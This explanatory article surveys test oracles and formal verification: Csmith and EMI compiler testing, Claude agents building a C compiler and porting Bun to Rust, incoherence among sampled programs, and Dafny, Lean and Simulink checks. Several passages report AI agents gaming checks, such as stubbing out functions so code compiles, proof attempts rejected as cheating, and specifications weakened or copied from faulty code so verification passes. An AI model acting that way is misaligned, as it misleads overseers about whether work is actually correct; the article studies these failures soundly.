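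The tester still had to know that the order date shouldn't matter. If a model misread the policy and wrote a test that assumed the delivery date shouldn't matter, the test would pass the faulty function and reject a correct one, because the assumed relation between the two outputs determines what counts as correct. Even when that relation is right, the method misses errors that affect both outputs in the same way. For instance, if the tester moves all three dates forward by a week, the faulty function passes every time.

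### How Csmith gives a random program one meaning

This kind of testing is best developed for compilers, which translate source code into instructions a processor can run. Nobody can easily say what a large random program should print, but it should print the same thing whichever C compiler is used. Csmith, a tool by Yang and colleagues, generates random C programs. A test harness compiles each program with several compilers and compares the outputs.

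The comparison only works if the program has exactly one meaning. The 1999 C standard lists 191 kinds of undefined behaviour, such as overflowing a signed integer, which leave a program without any defined meaning. It also lists 52 kinds of unspecified behaviour, where a compiler may choose between several options. *Isolating a Free-Range Miscompilation*, another post on Regehr's blog, warns that two compilers can disagree for these reasons even if neither has a bug. Csmith avoids the problem as it builds each program:

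1. It randomly picks a construct that C allows at that point, such as a loop or an assignment, and picks or creates the variables the construct needs.
2. It analyses which variables the new code may read or change. If the result could depend on the compiler's choices, it discards the code and tries again. For example, it rejects `p + func()` if `func` might change `p`, because the compiler may evaluate either part first.
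3. It adds checks around arithmetic that could overflow and keeps array positions within bounds.
4. It ends the program by printing a checksum, a single number calculated from the program's global variables.

If two compilers that use the same integer sizes produce different checksums for the same program, at least one of them has a bug. Over three years, Yang and colleagues reported more than 325 bugs to the developers of 11 compilers, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM, the two main open-source compilers. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others.

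One of the bugs was in a version of GCC that shipped with Ubuntu Linux. When a program compared 1 with 255 and the two numbers were stored in different types, the compiled code treated 1 as greater. This happened at every optimisation level, the setting that controls how much a compiler does to make a program fast. Testers often compare two optimisation levels of one compiler so that they don't need a second compiler, but that would have missed this bug because every level gave the same wrong result.

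### Do compilers fail together?

Yang and colleagues never saw two unrelated compilers print the same wrong output, and they contrast this with Knight and Leveson's results. They suggest that most compiler bugs are in the stages that transform a compiler's internal version of the program, and that these internal versions differ greatly between compilers.

The two findings differ partly because Knight and Leveson counted all joint failures, whereas Yang and colleagues looked for identical wrong outputs. A checksum can take so many values that two compilers with different bugs would almost never produce the same wrong one. The anti-missile programs gave yes-or-no answers, so two wrong programs often gave the same answer. Differential testing therefore works much better on a program with a large, detailed output than on one that only approves or refuses, like the refund function.

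Yang and colleagues also acknowledge that they would have missed an error that every compiler under test shared. Csmith can only test the part of C that it generates, which in 2011 left out strings, floating-point numbers and recursion, among other things. Avoiding undefined behaviour restricts the programs further. In *CSMITHEDGE*, Even-Mendoza, Cadar and Donaldson argue that heavy restrictions on the programs' form may limit which bugs the programs can expose, and investigate relaxing those restrictions.

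*GapForge* (2026) chooses inputs differently, using a language model to write test programs for parts of the compiler that existing tests don't reach. But a test can run faulty code without revealing the fault. When Yang and colleagues added Csmith's programs to the compilers' own test suites, the tests executed hardly any more of the compilers' code, yet Csmith had found bugs that those suites missed.

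### Deleting code that never runs

Equivalence modulo inputs (EMI) is a form of metamorphic testing for compilers. *Compiler Validation via Equivalence Modulo Inputs* (Le, Afshari and Su) starts from a program and a particular input and records which parts run. It then deletes some of the code that didn't run, which shouldn't change the output for that input.

Suppose a program reads a number n, sets a total to 10, doubles the total if n is greater than 100, and prints the total. When n is 5, the doubling never happens, so a tester can delete it and both versions must still print 10. They would print different totals if n were 500. A compiler has to translate each version for every possible n, so the deletion can change its work considerably. For example, without the doubling, it can replace the total with the constant 10. If the two compiled versions print different totals when n is 5, the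 compiler has translated at least one of them wrongly.

Le and colleagues report 147 confirmed bugs from eleven months of testing. That count can't be used to rank EMI against Csmith, because the two projects tested different versions of the compilers for different lengths of time, and Le and colleagues used Csmith to write many of their starting programs. Their first tools, Orion and Athena, deleted or inserted code only in parts of the program that didn't run. In *Finding Compiler Bugs via Live Code Mutation*, Sun, Le and Su extended the method to code that does run. In *QEMI* (2026), Luo, Xia and colleagues applied the method to software for quantum computers, where testers often have no reliable record of what a program should do.

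EMI needs no second compiler, because deleting code that doesn't run can't change the correct output. But it can miss a bug in code that does run if the compiler makes the same mistake in both versions. If a program used Ubuntu's faulty comparison, deleting unrelated code would probably leave the wrong answer unchanged, but compiling the program with another compiler and comparing the results would expose the error.

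### A C compiler written by Claude

*Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (Carlini, Anthropic, February 2026) reports that 16 Claude agents wrote a C compiler in two weeks, producing 100,000 lines of Rust at a cost of just under $20,000. The compiler can build a version of the Linux kernel that boots on three types of processor.

Carlini gave the agents existing compiler test suites, and the finished compiler passed 99% of the tests in most of them, including GCC's "torture test" suite. The agents also tried to get open-source projects such as SQLite and Redis to compile. People had written the suites and the projects before the compiler existed, so these checks were independent of the agents in an important respect.

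The Linux kernel was harder to use as a test. It either worked or failed as a whole, so all the agents ran into the same bug and overwrote each other's repairs. Carlini solved this by using GCC as a trusted reference. A harness compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC and a random selection with Claude's compiler. If the kernel worked, the files in that selection were not at fault. If it failed, the harness recompiled some of them with GCC and tried again to narrow down the fault. Some faults appeared only when Claude's compiler had compiled both files in a particular pair, and Carlini needed a further search to find those pairs.

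GCC helped to locate faults, but the test of correctness was whether the kernel worked. A mistranslation in kernel code that didn't run during the test would have gone unnoticed. The method also relied on GCC's translations being correct. Claude probably learned from published compilers, so its compiler could in principle repeat one of GCC's mistakes, though Carlini reports no such case.

A user then ran Claude's compiler on randomly generated programs, and it mistranslated 14 of 101 programs from Csmith and 5 of 101 from YARPGen. Regehr (2026), whose research group created both tools, continued the testing. YARPGen predicts what each of its programs should print, so a tester can detect an error without a second compiler. Regehr reduced each failing program to a few lines and asked OpenAI's Codex to repair the compiler. After 11 repairs, neither tool found another mistranslation in an overnight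 run of about 200,000 programs.

If those runs were a fair sample, we can be 95% confident that the repaired compiler mistranslates fewer than about 1.5 in 100,000 of the programs that each tool generates. That is little evidence about other programs, and Regehr has no doubt that bugs remain in the parts of C that the tools don't cover.

Most of the bugs were mistakes a programmer would make by implementing C without reading the standard closely. Several involved conversions between signed and unsigned numbers. In one, the compiler could treat a negative number as a large positive one after converting it to a longer type. The agents had misread parts of the specification, and test suites written by other people hadn't revealed these errors. The suites' expected answers were independent, but their programs didn't combine the language's features the way random programs do.

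Random testing can also mislead whoever is fixing the code. While reducing one failing program, Regehr accidentally introduced undefined behaviour, so the program no longer had a correct output. Codex tried to change the compiler to fit that program and went badly wrong, and Regehr discarded the work. An agent working alone might have kept the change, since the reduced program looked like any other failing test.

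### Moving Bun from Zig to Rust

The port of Bun had an advantage over the C compiler because an earlier version of the same program already worked. Bun runs JavaScript programs outside a web browser, and Anthropic bought it in December 2025. Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, describes how around 64 Claude instances at a time translated Bun's 535,496 lines of code from the Zig programming language to Rust over 11 days in May. Sumner, who created Bun and now works at Anthropic, wanted the new version to behave like the old one, but with Rust's protection against many memory errors.

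The main oracle was Bun's existing test suite, which is written in TypeScript, so the team could run it on either version. On one Linux system, the suite contained 60,624 tests, which made about 1.39 million checks. Sumner says the team skipped or deleted none of the tests and merged the port only when every test passed on every platform. Separate Claude sessions also reviewed each change without seeing the reasoning of the session that wrote it.

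Earlier in the project, the agents only had to make the code compile. They did this partly by replacing functions that didn't compile with stubs, which are placeholders that do none of the function's work. Compiling the code doesn't reveal whether a function is a stub, so Sumner had to tell the reviewers to reject such workarounds.

By July, users and developers had found 19 regressions, all of which the team has fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently:

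- Zig runs the code inside an assertion, a built-in check, in every version of a program. The Rust form that Claude used removes it from release versions. One assertion also did necessary work for live page updates, so the feature worked in debug versions and sometimes failed in release versions.
- When some text ended in a stray extra byte, the old version ignored the byte but the new one crashed.
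- A placeholder value reduced the number of long file names that Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272, and some real projects exceeded the new limit.

In each case, the old and new versions behave differently on the same input. Running both on many random inputs could have revealed some of these differences, but only if the inputs were suitable and the testers used release versions. Sumner does not describe such a comparison. After the merge, the team started running Bun's parsers, which read code and configuration files, continuously on generated inputs. By July, 100 billion runs had led to about 15 proposed fixes. Without a second program to compare against, this testing is good at finding crashes but usually misses wrong results that don't cause a crash.

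The old version was also an imperfect guide. Claude copied an error in one array position from the Zig code, and the smaller file-name limit then let users trigger it. One of the existing tests expected Bun to reject a configuration file with 25,000 levels of nesting, which was more than the old parser could handle. The Rust parser used less memory and could read the file, so it failed the test. The test was written to prevent a crash, but it also required the new parser to keep the old one's limit.

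### What disagreement proves

Most new programs have no earlier version to compare with, but a team can ask a model for several programs for the same task and compare them with each other. Valentin, Madadi and colleagues (2026) show in *Incoherence as Oracle-less Measure of Error in LLM-Based Code Generation* that the amount of disagreement between the programs sets a minimum for the model's error rate.

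Let f be the correct program, and let X be an input drawn at random from those the program will receive in use. The error E is the chance that a program P, sampled from the model, gives the wrong output on X. The incoherence I is the chance that two separately sampled programs, P₁ and P₂, give different outputs on X. If they differ, at least one of them differs from f, so

I ≤ Pr(P₁(X) ≠ f(X)) + Pr(P₂(X) ≠ f(X)) = 2E.

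The error is therefore at least half the incoherence. A team can estimate I by running the programs, without knowing f.

Suppose a model has written ten refund functions. Some count the refund period from the order date, and the rest count it from another date. The test is a refund claim whose answer depends on which date the function uses. The table shows what happens when a tester draws two functions at random, putting the first back before drawing the second.

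| Functions that count from the order date | Chance that two disagree | Minimum error | True error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 3 of 10 | 42% | 21% | 30% |
| 7 of 10 | 42% | 21% | 70% |
| 10 of 10 | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The minimum holds in every row, but it is the same whether a minority or a majority of the functions contain the misreading. Ten functions that all share the misreading agree with each other as completely as ten correct ones.

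Valentin and colleagues say that their method never raises a false alarm, which follows from their assumption that each task has exactly one correct output for each input. Many real specifications don't determine every output. If a refund policy doesn't cover parcels that never arrive, two refund functions may return different results for one. The difference reveals the gap in the policy but doesn't prove that either function is faulty.

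### How little agreement proves

Valentin and colleagues tested the idea with 16 models on two collections of short Python tasks, MBPP and HumanEval. Each model wrote ten programs per task, and the researchers compared the programs' outputs on 1,000 generated inputs. They used a known correct program for each task only to measure the true error.

| Average over the 16 models | MBPP | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|
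| Number of tasks | 426 | 164 |
| Tasks with errors on which the programs disagreed | 69% | 66% |
| Mean error on all tasks | 30% | 11% |
| Mean error when the programs agreed | 19% | 5% |

Disagreement among the programs revealed about two thirds of the tasks on which a model made errors. Agreement was mildly reassuring, since the error rate was lower when all the programs agreed. But on MBPP, a program still gave the wrong output 19% of the time on tasks with no observed disagreement.

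With GPT-4o on MBPP, increasing the number of inputs from 100 to 10,000 raised the share of faulty tasks detected only from 68% to 74%. Sampling more programs helped more, with detection rising from 40% for two programs to 72% for ten and 81% for fifty. This suggests that the programs often shared the undetected errors, and no input can make programs disagree if they all apply the same wrong rule.

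Raising the temperature, a setting that controls how varied a model's output is, also increased detection on MBPP, from 54% at 0.2 to about 81% at 1. Some of this gain may come from extra errors that are easy to detect. Valentin and colleagues sampled each model separately, so they did not test whether mixing models would help. Nogueira and colleagues' results suggest it would.

A team needs only a fairly small sample to show that disagreement is rare. If it finds no difference in 299 comparisons, each using a new pair of programs and a new input, it can be 95% confident that the incoherence is at most 1%. But the inequality only sets a minimum for the error, so the error can still be high when incoherence is low.

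The researchers also ranked the models by how many tasks produced disagreement, and the result closely matched a ranking based on true errors (correlations of 0.92 and 0.94). They conclude that incoherence can replace an oracle when comparing models. That seems reasonable as long as nobody optimises for low incoherence, because a developer could improve a model's score by making its programs more alike without making them correct more often.

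## What does a mathematical proof add, and what does it still take on trust?

A proof shows that a program meets its specification on every input, including those no tester thought to try. It doesn't show that the specification describes what people want. A model can write the proof without weakening the result, because a separate program checks it. But if a model writes the specification, its specification determines what the proof shows.

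### A specification, a program and a proof

Dafny is a programming language with a built-in verifier. Breen, Letson and colleagues (2026), in *AxDafny*, explain it with a routine that adds up the whole numbers from 0 to n. The file contains three things:

- The specification has a precondition, n ≥ 0, and a postcondition, which requires the result s to equal n(n + 1)/2.
- The program is a loop. It starts with i and s at 0. Each pass adds 1 to i and then adds i to s, until i reaches n.
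- The proof is mainly a loop invariant, a statement that stays true on every pass. Here it is s = i(i + 1)/2.

The verifier must show that the invariant holds at the start, that each pass preserves it, and that it gives the right result at the end. The invariant holds at the start because i and s are both 0. If it holds before a pass, the new total is i(i + 1)/2 + (i + 1), which equals (i + 1)(i + 2)/2, so it still holds afterwards. When the loop ends, i equals n and the invariant becomes the postcondition. Dafny turns these steps into logical formulas and gives them to an automatic solver. Unlike a test, which checks a single value of n, this argument covers every n.

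In Lean, a language for both mathematics and programs, a person, a search tool or a model supplies a complete proof. A small program called the kernel then checks each step against fixed rules of logic, regardless of how the proof was found. Dafny's users have to trust its whole verifier and solver, which are much larger than Lean's kernel.

### Why a model may write the proof

Suppose a model proposes the invariant s = i² for the adding routine. The invariant holds when i is 0 or 1, but after the second pass i is 2 and s is 3, not 4, so the verifier rejects it. A bad proof therefore wastes time but can't make the verifier accept a wrong program.

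Suppose the model changes the postcondition to s ≥ 0. A program that always returns 0 meets this specification, and the proof is valid. The verifier accepts the proof because it compares the program only with the specification.

If the verifier works correctly, it never accepts a program that breaks the specification on any input. The same model can therefore write both the program and the proof, because the verifier has no misses that could coincide with the model's errors. The remaining errors are those the specification permits.

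This holds only if the model can't bypass the verifier. Dafny lets an author assume a fact without proof, turn off verification for part of a file, or declare that some code was verified elsewhere. Breen and colleagues reject files that use these features and check that the original preconditions and postconditions are still there. A model then checks for subtler cheats, such as redefining a term so that a condition is always true. Unlike the proof, this check depends on a model's judgement.

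The precautions are necessary. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on writing whole Lean repositories and proving them correct. For 14% of the specifications that the strongest agent failed to prove, the grader had rejected its attempt as cheating.

### A sorted list with nothing in it

A specification can be too weak in the same way as a property-based test. Suppose a sorting routine has to meet only the condition that

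output[i] ≤ output[j] whenever i < j.

The verifier will then accept the routine that always returns an empty list, because there are no positions to compare.

The specification must also require the output to be a rearrangement of the input, with the same number of copies of each value. If it only required each list to contain every number in the other, a routine could turn [3, 1, 3] into [1, 3] and still meet that requirement.

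A precondition can also make a proof worthless. The proof covers only inputs that satisfy the precondition, so if none do, every program passes. *Beyond Type-checking* (Nair, Liu and colleagues, 2026) includes a hand-built example of such a specification. Its postcondition accepted all the correct outputs in the tests and rejected all the wrong ones, but its precondition accepted none of the inputs that the program needed to handle. Testing only the postcondition can therefore miss this fault, though the example doesn't show how often models make it.

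### The wrong refund policy, proved

A specification can also be precise and complete but wrong. Suppose the model that misread the refund policy writes this one:

the program grants a refund exactly when claim date − order date ≤ 30.

The specification gives one answer for every claim, and the program performs the same calculation, so the proof is immediate. The shop now has a proof that its program is correct, but the customer who claims on 5 April, 26 days after delivery, still doesn't get a refund.

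If someone had written the specification from the policy, using the delivery date, the verifier would have rejected the program without anyone having to pick a claim between 1 and 9 April or notice that downloads can't reveal the fault. With a proof, a generator and checker therefore no longer share test data, but they can still share a reading of the policy. In Zave and Jackson's notation, a proof establishes P ⊨ S but not S ∧ W ⊨ R.

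### Clover's six comparisons

One early response was to have the generator describe the same program in several forms and look for contradictions between them. *Clover* (Sun, Sheng and colleagues, 2023) asks for code, formal annotations (the Dafny specification) and an ordinary-English description (the docstring). Clover then compares each pair in both directions, for six checks in total.

Only one of Clover's six checks is a proof, in which Dafny verifies that the code meets the annotations. In the other five, GPT-4 tries to rebuild the code, annotations or docstring from one of the others. For one of these, it writes new code from the annotations alone, and Clover runs the new and original code on the same inputs. If the annotations required only an ordered list, GPT-4 might write a proper sorting routine. Its output would differ from the original program's empty list, so Clover would reject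 the set. Dafny compares original and rebuilt annotations by trying to prove them equivalent, while GPT-4 judges whether two docstrings mean the same thing.

Sun and colleagues tested Clover on 60 textbook programs, each with one correct version and three incorrect ones. According to the Stanford AI Lab's project page, *Clover*, one run of the checks accepted 45 of the correct versions (75%), and repeating each check ten times raised this to 52 (87%). Clover rejected all the incorrect versions in both cases. In a separate collection of programs written by people, it found six incorrect programs and accepted 89% of the correct ones.

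However, the three texts can agree with each other and still be wrong. If a model that misread the refund policy writes all three, each will count from the order date. All six checks can then pass, because the code will meet the annotations and any text that GPT-4 rebuilds from another will contain the same rule.

Clover has a better chance if the docstring is the shop's own policy. GPT-4 would translate the annotations into English as "30 days from order" and might detect the mismatch with "delivery" in the policy. But it might also misinterpret the policy the same way the generator did. Sun and colleagues make the calls to GPT-4 separately so that one answer can't influence the next, but they acknowledge that "bias inherent in the model" remains. The 100% rejection rate doesn't measure this risk, because the incorrect versions came from a hand-designed test set, not from GPT-4's own mistakes.

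### Proving the specification complete

*VeriEquivBench* (Zeng, Che and colleagues, 2026) replaces the rebuilding with a second proof. Dafny first proves that the program meets the specification, as usual. It then tries to prove the converse, that the specification allows only the output the program produces. A program and specification that pass both get what Zeng and colleagues call the equivalence score.

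A program that returns the larger of two numbers, a and b, might have a specification that requires only a result of at least a. If a is 3 and b is 7, the program returns 7, but the specification also allows 3 or 100. The second proof fails because the specification allows these other results. Requiring the result to be at least b as well rules out 3 but not 100. To rule out 100, the specification must also require the result to be either a or b.

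By this measure, many accepted specifications are incomplete. Only 76% of the entries in the DafnySynthesis benchmark counted as complete, along with 61% in Clover's collection and 43% in DafnyBench, which wasn't designed to test completeness. These figures may understate the number of good specifications, because Dafny can fail to find a proof that exists and because some specifications deliberately allow several outputs. For example, a specification may let a search routine return any position where a value occurs, even though the program returns only one.

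A program can also earn the score and still be wrong. The misread refund function, for example, is exactly equivalent to its specification, which contains the same misreading. Zeng and colleagues therefore add a step that translates the specification back into ordinary language for the user to confirm. In their experiments, Claude 4 took the user's place, which brings back the risk of a shared misreading.

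On a set of new problems, GPT-5 had the highest rate of equivalent programs and specifications, at 2.65%, but many of these solved a simplified version of the problem. Claude 4 Sonnet solved 76% of Clover's problems but none of the new ones, even with four attempts at each.

### How often do models produce verified programs?

Models and agents do much better when someone else supplies the specification. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) compared Dafny, Lean and Verus (a verifier for Rust programs). *P³* (2026) describes an agent that plans the program and its proof together. The table also includes Breen and colleagues' agent, which uses the verifier's error messages to repair its work, and the repositories from *Vero*.

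| Study | Task | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Bursuc and colleagues | Programs in Dafny, Verus and Lean | 82%, 44% and 27% |
| *P³* | 189 short Lean tasks | 75% |
| Breen and colleagues | 250 competition problems in Dafny | 56% |
| Ye and colleagues | 43 Lean repositories | 63% (27 repositories) |

The studies' tasks and models differ too much to rank their results against each other. GPT-5.5 solved only 12% of the competition problems in a single attempt, so the verifier's feedback probably accounts for much of the agent's success. In Ye and colleagues' study, the best agent proved 87% of the individual specifications but completed only 27 of the 43 repositories. An unproved specification may mean that a proof is missing or that the code is wrong, so a nearly finished repository has no overall guarantee.

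A verified program can also be useless in practice. Breen and colleagues ran 127 verified solutions to easy and medium problems on the original competition's tests, and only 38 passed. The other 89 all exceeded the time or memory limit, though none gave a wrong answer. This was partly because of the translation from Dafny to Python, which can be slow. The specifications also set no limits on time or memory, so the agent could choose a slow method that was easier to prove correct.

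### Proofs against faulty specifications

In these studies, the specification comes with the task, but it can still be wrong. In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) audited CLEVER, a benchmark of 161 Lean tasks with human-written specifications. They judged 80 of the specifications faulty, and CLEVER's creators accepted every finding.

In 15 cases, the author wrote "and" instead of "if … then". In a refund program, this mistake would turn "if the claim is late, refuse it" into "the claim is late and the program refuses it". No program can meet that condition for a claim made on time. In 21 cases, the author misread the task description.

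An agent running Claude Opus 4.6 proved 104 programs correct against CLEVER's specifications, but 34 of those specifications were faulty. Attempts to write and prove programs exposed only about half of the faults. Most were exposed when an agent wrote its own specification from the description and tried to prove it equivalent to CLEVER's. A second reading of the requirement therefore caught errors that a proof had missed, although in 13 tasks both readings were defensible.

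The models have also improved since CLEVER, which reported complete success on 1 of 161 tasks. In the audit, the Claude agent wrote a valid specification and a program proved to meet it on 151 of the 157 feasible tasks. However, the agents themselves judged which specifications were valid, so this figure is less certain than the proofs.

### When a model writes the specification beside faulty code

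Almost all of this evidence concerns tasks where the model starts from a description or a given specification. In practice, a team may ask a model to write a specification for an existing program that may be wrong. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 500 correct and 903 faulty C programs from programming contests. Three models were given each program and its requirement, but not told whether the program was correct, and each wrote a specification for the verifier Frama-C.

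A faithful specification should make verification fail when the program is faulty. For each model, only about a quarter of the faulty programs got a faithful specification. Most of the other specifications were invalid, wrong or too complex to classify, but some allowed the faulty program to pass. This happened 185 times across the three models. In 111 of these cases the specification matched the program's wrong behaviour, and in the other 74 it was too weak to rule that behaviour out.

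Wang and colleagues' counts also show how much a team in this situation can learn from a successful proof. The last column gives the share of verified programs that would be faulty if half of all submitted programs were faulty.

| Model | Correct programs verified | Faulty programs verified | Faulty share of verified programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 25.2% | 3.7% | 13% |
| DeepSeek-v4-pro | 15.6% | 7.6% | 33% |
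| GPT-5.4-mini | 14.6% | 9.2% | 39% |

All of these proofs could be valid. The models ran with their reasoning modes off and wrote each specification in one pass, so a more careful process might do better. Letting the models revise their work with feedback from the verifier raised the share of faithful specifications for faulty programs from 25% to 29%.

Models may follow the code because a specification copied from it is the easiest to prove, even though it checks almost nothing. One of the correct programs, for example, counts the cells in a diamond-shaped figure with the formula 2n(n − 1) + 1. When GPT-5.5 saw only the code, it copied the formula into the specification, and Frama-C proved the program correct immediately. When the model also saw the requirement, which builds the figure layer by layer, it wrote a specification closer to that description, and Frama-C could not complete the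 proof.

A failed proof is also hard to interpret, because the specification may be correct and the proof merely difficult. *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) checked specifications against concrete examples and had a model prove that they accepted each correct one. The best model's specifications passed on 28% of tasks, but the same model could prove all the examples for only 30% of the specifications that experts had written. The low score therefore reflects the difficulty of the proofs at least as much as the quality of the specifications.

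Ordinary tests can help expose a faulty specification. In *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026), two models together produced annotations that allowed 98% of 110 Dafny programs to be verified. Test cases exposed weak postconditions even when the program had passed verification. A team could expose the misread refund specification the same way, by checking it against the answer the policy requires for the 5 April claim.

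### From the source code to the processor

A proof about source code doesn't cover the compiler, which may translate a correct program wrongly. There are two main ways to extend the proof to the compiled program.

In translation validation, a separate tool checks each run of the compiler by trying to prove that the translated or optimised program behaves only in ways the original allows. Suppose a C compiler replaces (x × 2)/2 with x. The validator should accept the change if x is a signed integer, because C leaves signed overflow undefined. It should reject the change if x is an unsigned 32-bit integer, because when x is 2³¹ the original gives 0 but the replacement gives 2³¹.

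The compiler can be as large and complicated as its developers like, because the validator checks only its output. But the validator has to run on every compilation, and it may fail to find a proof for a correct translation. It also needs a description of what C programs mean. If that description treated unsigned overflow as undefined, the validator would approve the wrong translation.

The other approach is to prove the compiler correct once. Xavier Leroy and colleagues did this for CompCert, a C compiler, using the proof assistant Rocq (formerly Coq). They proved that if a source program has no undefined behaviour and CompCert successfully compiles it, the compiled program behaves as the source program allows. The proof doesn't guarantee that CompCert will compile every such program.

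CompCert uses translation validation for some compilation steps. When it assigns a program's values to the processor's registers, unproved code proposes an assignment and a proved validator checks it. A model that writes proofs for Lean's kernel to check plays the same role as the unproved code, because its mistakes can make the process fail but can't make the checker accept a wrong answer.

Csmith's developers used their random program generator to test CompCert and found wrong translations only outside the proved part. One problem arose because CompCert's description of the PowerPC processor left out a limit on the size of a number inside an instruction. CompCert could therefore produce an instruction that the processor doesn't have, even though the proof was valid for the processor as described.

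### What every proof still trusts

Even a complete proof relies on several things that it does not establish:

- **The specification.** It has to state what people want, for the right inputs, and include any limits on time and memory that matter. Ye and colleagues' benchmark accepts formal proofs that a specification is contradictory, but they acknowledge that this can't show a consistent one to be right. For some tasks, such as recognising a pedestrian with a neural network, nobody knows how to write a full specification.
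- **The assumptions.** A proof may use facts that its author declared true without proving them. Ye and colleagues accept only a fixed list of such axioms.
- **The model of the language and hardware.** Dafny's integers have no upper limit. If someone copied the adding routine into C with ordinary 32-bit integers, the total would overflow once n reached 65,536, although the proof in Dafny is correct.
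- **The match between the proved program and the one that runs.** Lean lets a programmer attach a separate implementation to a function, so that the proof concerns one piece of code and the computer runs another. Ye and colleagues screen for this as a form of cheating. A compiler without a proof or a validator creates the same kind of gap.
- **The proof checker.** An error in Lean's kernel or Dafny's verifier could let a false proof through. A small kernel is easier to inspect, and a team can check the same proof with a second kernel that other people wrote. But each kernel is itself a compiled program, so a faulty or compromised compiler could affect the checker as well as the code it checks.

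## Can a shared tool hide an error from every check?

A shared tool can hide an error from every check that depends on it. Tests, a second program and even a proof can all support the same wrong answer if they rely on the same faulty compiler, library or simulator. To expose the error, a check must get its expected answer without that tool and use an input on which the tool goes wrong.

### One missing leap day

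Suppose the shop's refund function correctly counts from delivery, but the date library it calls leaves out 29 February. A parcel arrives on 10 February 2028 and the customer claims a refund on 12 March. That is 31 days later, one day past the policy's limit. The library counts only 30 days, so the function grants the refund.

| Check | What happens | Does it reveal the error? |
|---|---|---|
| Another company's model reviews the function | The function follows the policy | No |
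| A test uses the library to work out the expected answer | Both count 30 days | No |
| A second refund function calls the same library | Both grant the refund | No |
| Another compiler compiles the function and the library | The count is still 30 | No |
| A proof assumes that the library counts correctly | The proof is valid | No |
| Someone counts the days on a calendar and writes the test | The test expects a refusal | Yes |
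| A second refund function calls an unrelated library | The functions disagree | Yes |

Changing the model or the compiler doesn't help here, because the number of days still comes from the library. The calendar test also needs the right date, because for this parcel the missing day changes the decision only for a claim on 12 March.

A compiler can mask an error in the same way. The version of GCC that treated 1 as greater than 255 would have produced the same wrong result in a program and in a test that made the same comparison. A test runner could hide any error by reporting a pass for tests it never ran. Sion and April's harness did the opposite and failed valid tests, which is easier to notice because somebody complains when a release is blocked.

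Besides comparing different compilers or optimisation levels, testers can compare two versions of one compiler, as *Solsmith* (2025) describes. This comparison is good at finding errors that a recent change introduced, but an error that has been in the compiler for years will be in both versions.

### When the program is a diagram

Engineers who build control systems for cars and aircraft often draw programs as diagrams instead of writing code. In MathWorks' Simulink, they connect blocks that each perform an operation, such as adding two signals. A simulator runs the diagram on a desktop computer, and a code generator translates it into C for the control system. Engineers call the diagram a model, but it is not an AI model.

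It can be hard to tell from a diagram exactly what it computes. *Bit-Precise Conformance Testing of Simulink Model Checkers* (Ishii, Tomita and colleagues, 2026) describes a block that divides 1 by its first input and multiplies the result by its second. With 8-bit whole numbers and inputs of 3 and 12, rounding down after each step would give 0, because a third rounds down to 0, but Simulink gives 4. If the inputs are 0 and 2, the division gives 127, the largest number the type can hold, and multiplying by 2 still gives 127. Yet a plain multiplication of 127 by 2 can give −2, because the result wraps round.

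According to Ishii and colleagues, MathWorks's documentation of its blocks often leaves such cases unclear. They suspect the simulator calculates at higher precision internally and rounds at the end. *Refinement-based verification of sequential implementations of Stateflow charts* (2011) describes a similar problem with Stateflow, the part of Simulink for systems that switch between states. Stateflow's exact meaning is described only informally or "is hidden in the simulation tool".

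If one company writes both the simulator and the code generator from one reading of the diagram language, the two can agree on an answer that contradicts the documentation or what users expect. In the division example, if the simulation and the C code both give 4, the tools are consistent, but the engineer who drew the diagram may have expected a different answer.

### Comparing the diagram with its code

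Back-to-back testing runs the same inputs through the simulated diagram and the generated code, and compares the outputs. AIT's *Get Confidence In Generated Code* recommends it when engineers don't fully understand or trust the code generator. MathWorks' *Numerical consistency of model and generated code simulation results* requires exact agreement for fixed-point numbers, which have a set number of digits after the point. Floating-point outputs must agree within a tolerance the user chooses.

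Comparing the generated code's output with the simulator's can find real faults. *Partition Based Differential Testing for Finding Embedded Code Generation Bugs in Simulink*, by Jiang, Cheng and colleagues, gives an example in which the generator translated a sine block into a call to the C library's sine function. For extremely large inputs, such as 1.74 × 10¹⁷, the library's answer differed from the simulator's. The difference was visible because the simulator calculated the sine differently.

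Testers can run the C code on a desktop computer or compile it for the device's own processor and run it there. MathWorks says full compliance with industry standards requires the processor test as well. The table shows which faults each comparison can reveal if the inputs reach the fault and the resulting difference exceeds the tolerance. The last column is for a test that runs the code on the processor and takes its expected answers from the requirements.

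| Where the fault is | Diagram against code on a desktop | Diagram against code on the processor | Requirements against code on the processor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator only | Yes | Yes | No, but the device works correctly |
| Code generator only | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Misreading shared by simulator and generator | No | No | Yes |
| Compiler for the device's processor | No | Yes | Yes |
| The diagram itself | No | No | Yes |

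Rouleau's *Different Results in Accelerated Mode Versus Normal Mode* explains that Simulink can speed up a simulation by generating code for it. A tester who compares the final C code with an accelerated simulation may therefore be using code-generation technology on both sides without realising it. The normal simulation mode avoids this.

The test inputs can also come from the same vendor. MathWorks' *How to Perform Back-to-Back Testing in Simulink* suggests generating them with Simulink Design Verifier, another of the company's tools. That tool is designed to exercise as much of the diagram as possible, but it has its own built-in assumptions about which cases matter.

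### Testing the tools against a separate meaning

Researchers who want to test such tools independently need a description of each block's behavior that doesn't come from the tool under test. Ishii and colleagues wrote logical formulas that specify the output of ten types of block down to the last bit. They used these formulas to test model checkers, programs that try to prove that a diagram has a certain property for every allowed input.

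Their procedure had three steps:

1. A program chose block settings and input values so that every pair of choices appeared together in at least one test. It built a small diagram around a single block for each test.
2. Simulink ran the diagram and recorded the output.
3. The model checker then had to prove that the block gives exactly that output for those inputs.

The researchers ran 2,168 tests on two model checkers. One was a third-party tool from a company that employs one of the researchers. It used the researchers' formulas, which they corrected repeatedly until it passed every test. The other was Design Verifier, whose 2020 version passed 94% of the tests and whose 2025 version passed 96%. Almost all the 2025 version's failures came from calculations with an infinite result, which the tool reported as unsupported.

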